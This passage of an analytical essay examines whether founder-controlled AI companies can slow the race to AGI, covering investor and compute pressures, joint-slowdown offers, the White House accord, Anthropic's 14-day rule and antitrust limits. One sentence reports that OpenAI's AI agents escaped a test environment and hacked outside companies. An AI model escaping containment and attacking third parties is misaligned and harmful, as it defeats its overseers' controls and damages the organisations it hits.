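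Racing may also work against the racer's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a founder whom investors can't overrule could stop racing, but would first have to believe the argument.

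### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals are the most obvious source of the pressure to race. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The need for capital creates pressure to race even before a company lists its shares. In September Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors may be more patient than public ones, but they would be unlikely to pay that price for a company they expected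 to fall behind.

Founders with voting control can resist investors more easily than they can escape computing commitments. Anthropic's future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, rose from about $266 billion to $895 billion across its 2026 filings. The larger figure equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate. If the payments fell evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $45 billion every six months, whether or not it had a new model to sell. The founders can't use their votes to cancel a contract, although Anthropic could still use the chips for safety research or to serve its existing models.

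Staff push in both directions. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 to get Altman back, but many signers of the July statement also work there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. But customers can also switch to a rival with a better model, and most of them would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe.

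Governments have both slowed AI companies and pushed them to move faster. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that American officials suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials also worry that a slowdown would help China, and President Trump backed building data centers quickly on the day he announced a safety agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

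A controlling founder can resist investors' demands, and perhaps some of the pressure from staff. But Musk and Zuckerberg face the other sources of pressure as much as Altman does.

### Offers to slow down together

On June 4, 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic said it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. Its scaling policy, which it relaxed in February, also makes a pause depend on what competitors have released.

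The same month, Amodei called for a law modeled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block a dangerous one.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. Its signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan explains that the statement asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

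Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

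Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. It limits nobody's speed, but companies could not trust one another's promises without something like it. (In the older race model, knowing how capable rivals are makes the race more dangerous. The model has no agreement for that knowledge to enforce.)

Leaders of companies with similar ownership gave different answers. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, and counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated approach. The controlling founders Musk and Zuckerberg therefore disagreed, as did the chief executives of Microsoft and Nvidia, which both have dispersed investors.

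In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting any of these people set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader, even if the fear behind the request was genuine.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and some by independent directors, Basu reports. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, which probably helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign it. In Gan's model, such audits do not slow the race, and even requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from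 5%, would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%.

### Anthropic's two weeks and OpenAI's yardstick

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced two steps the company would take alone. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, a limit aimed at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

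Anthropic's rule sets a waiting period of 14 days for each generation of Claude, and Amodei wants a law that would make it 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Over that span, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

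Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than six months. Still, the founders don't seem to have needed their new majority for this. Altman paused OpenAI's training in July without any founder's votes.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The founders' votes would matter far more for a decision to stop than for a six-week delay.

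Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed that measure, and had also written that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

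Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. A company could then obey the limit while its models became much more capable. The two companies most willing to slow down therefore still disagree about how to measure the capabilities they want to limit.

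### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains that a coordinated pause has this form.

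Safety may not be a defense in an antitrust suit over an agreed pause. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Judges might treat the risk of a catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. If a court decided that a pause had cost customers $10 billion, the companies could owe $30 billion.

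Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and highest if they make a formal agreement. Unfortunately, the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence that the companies had an agreement.

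In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks ambitious, since several leaders saying they like an essay is much less than a contract to stop work. But the suit shows that even public statements of support can lead to a lawsuit. Meta, whose founder had rejected coordination, was not among the defendants.

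Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

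A founder's majority offers no protection from any of this, since the company would owe the damages. It does help a company slow down alone, which is the only kind of slowdown that is clearly legal.

### A founder's promise and a founder's refusal

If governments solved the legal problem, founder control could make a joint slowdown easier to start and to keep. Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. At a listed company, a two-year slowdown would span eight quarterly reports and two annual elections of directors, and a hired chief executive might not last that long. Investors could have strong reasons to object. In an earlier example, a diversified fund gained from a coordinated six-month delay only if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe by at least four percentage points. Rivals deciding whether to sign would trust a chief executive's promise less if a successor could drop it.

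But a founder whom nobody can overrule can also break the promise without anyone's approval. Meta closed its model weights and, within five months, announced that it would open them again. Outside evaluators could report it if Zuckerberg broke an agreement, but Meta's other shareholders could not make him return to it.

A founder who never signs is a more serious problem. If four of the five companies in the race model agree to take every precaution and the fifth has an enmity of 0.8, the fifth's best choice is a safety level of about 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster if it wins. It wins about 30% of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is 6%, compared with zero if everyone had signed and 50% if nobody had. If a company that finishes second can also cause a catastrophe, as Gan assumes, the fifth company's 20% risk applies whether or not it wins.

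By this arithmetic, four companies would do much better to go ahead with the agreement without the fifth than to abandon it. But Anthropic's offer depends on what other developers near the frontier do, and any company would find it hard to watch a competitor take its customers for two years, so one refusal could end the agreement.

Any chief executive can refuse an agreement to slow the AI race. At Microsoft, a board that wanted the agreement could overrule or replace Nadella, but nobody at Meta can outvote Zuckerberg. Meta's other shareholders have shown little interest in catastrophic risk and might well have refused too, but they don't have the votes to decide the matter.

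A law could relieve the pressure to race. Felstead notes that if a statute required companies to stop at certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Meta would have to comply despite Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes, but those votes would let him decide whether Meta opposed such a law before it passed, as it opposed California's SB 1047.
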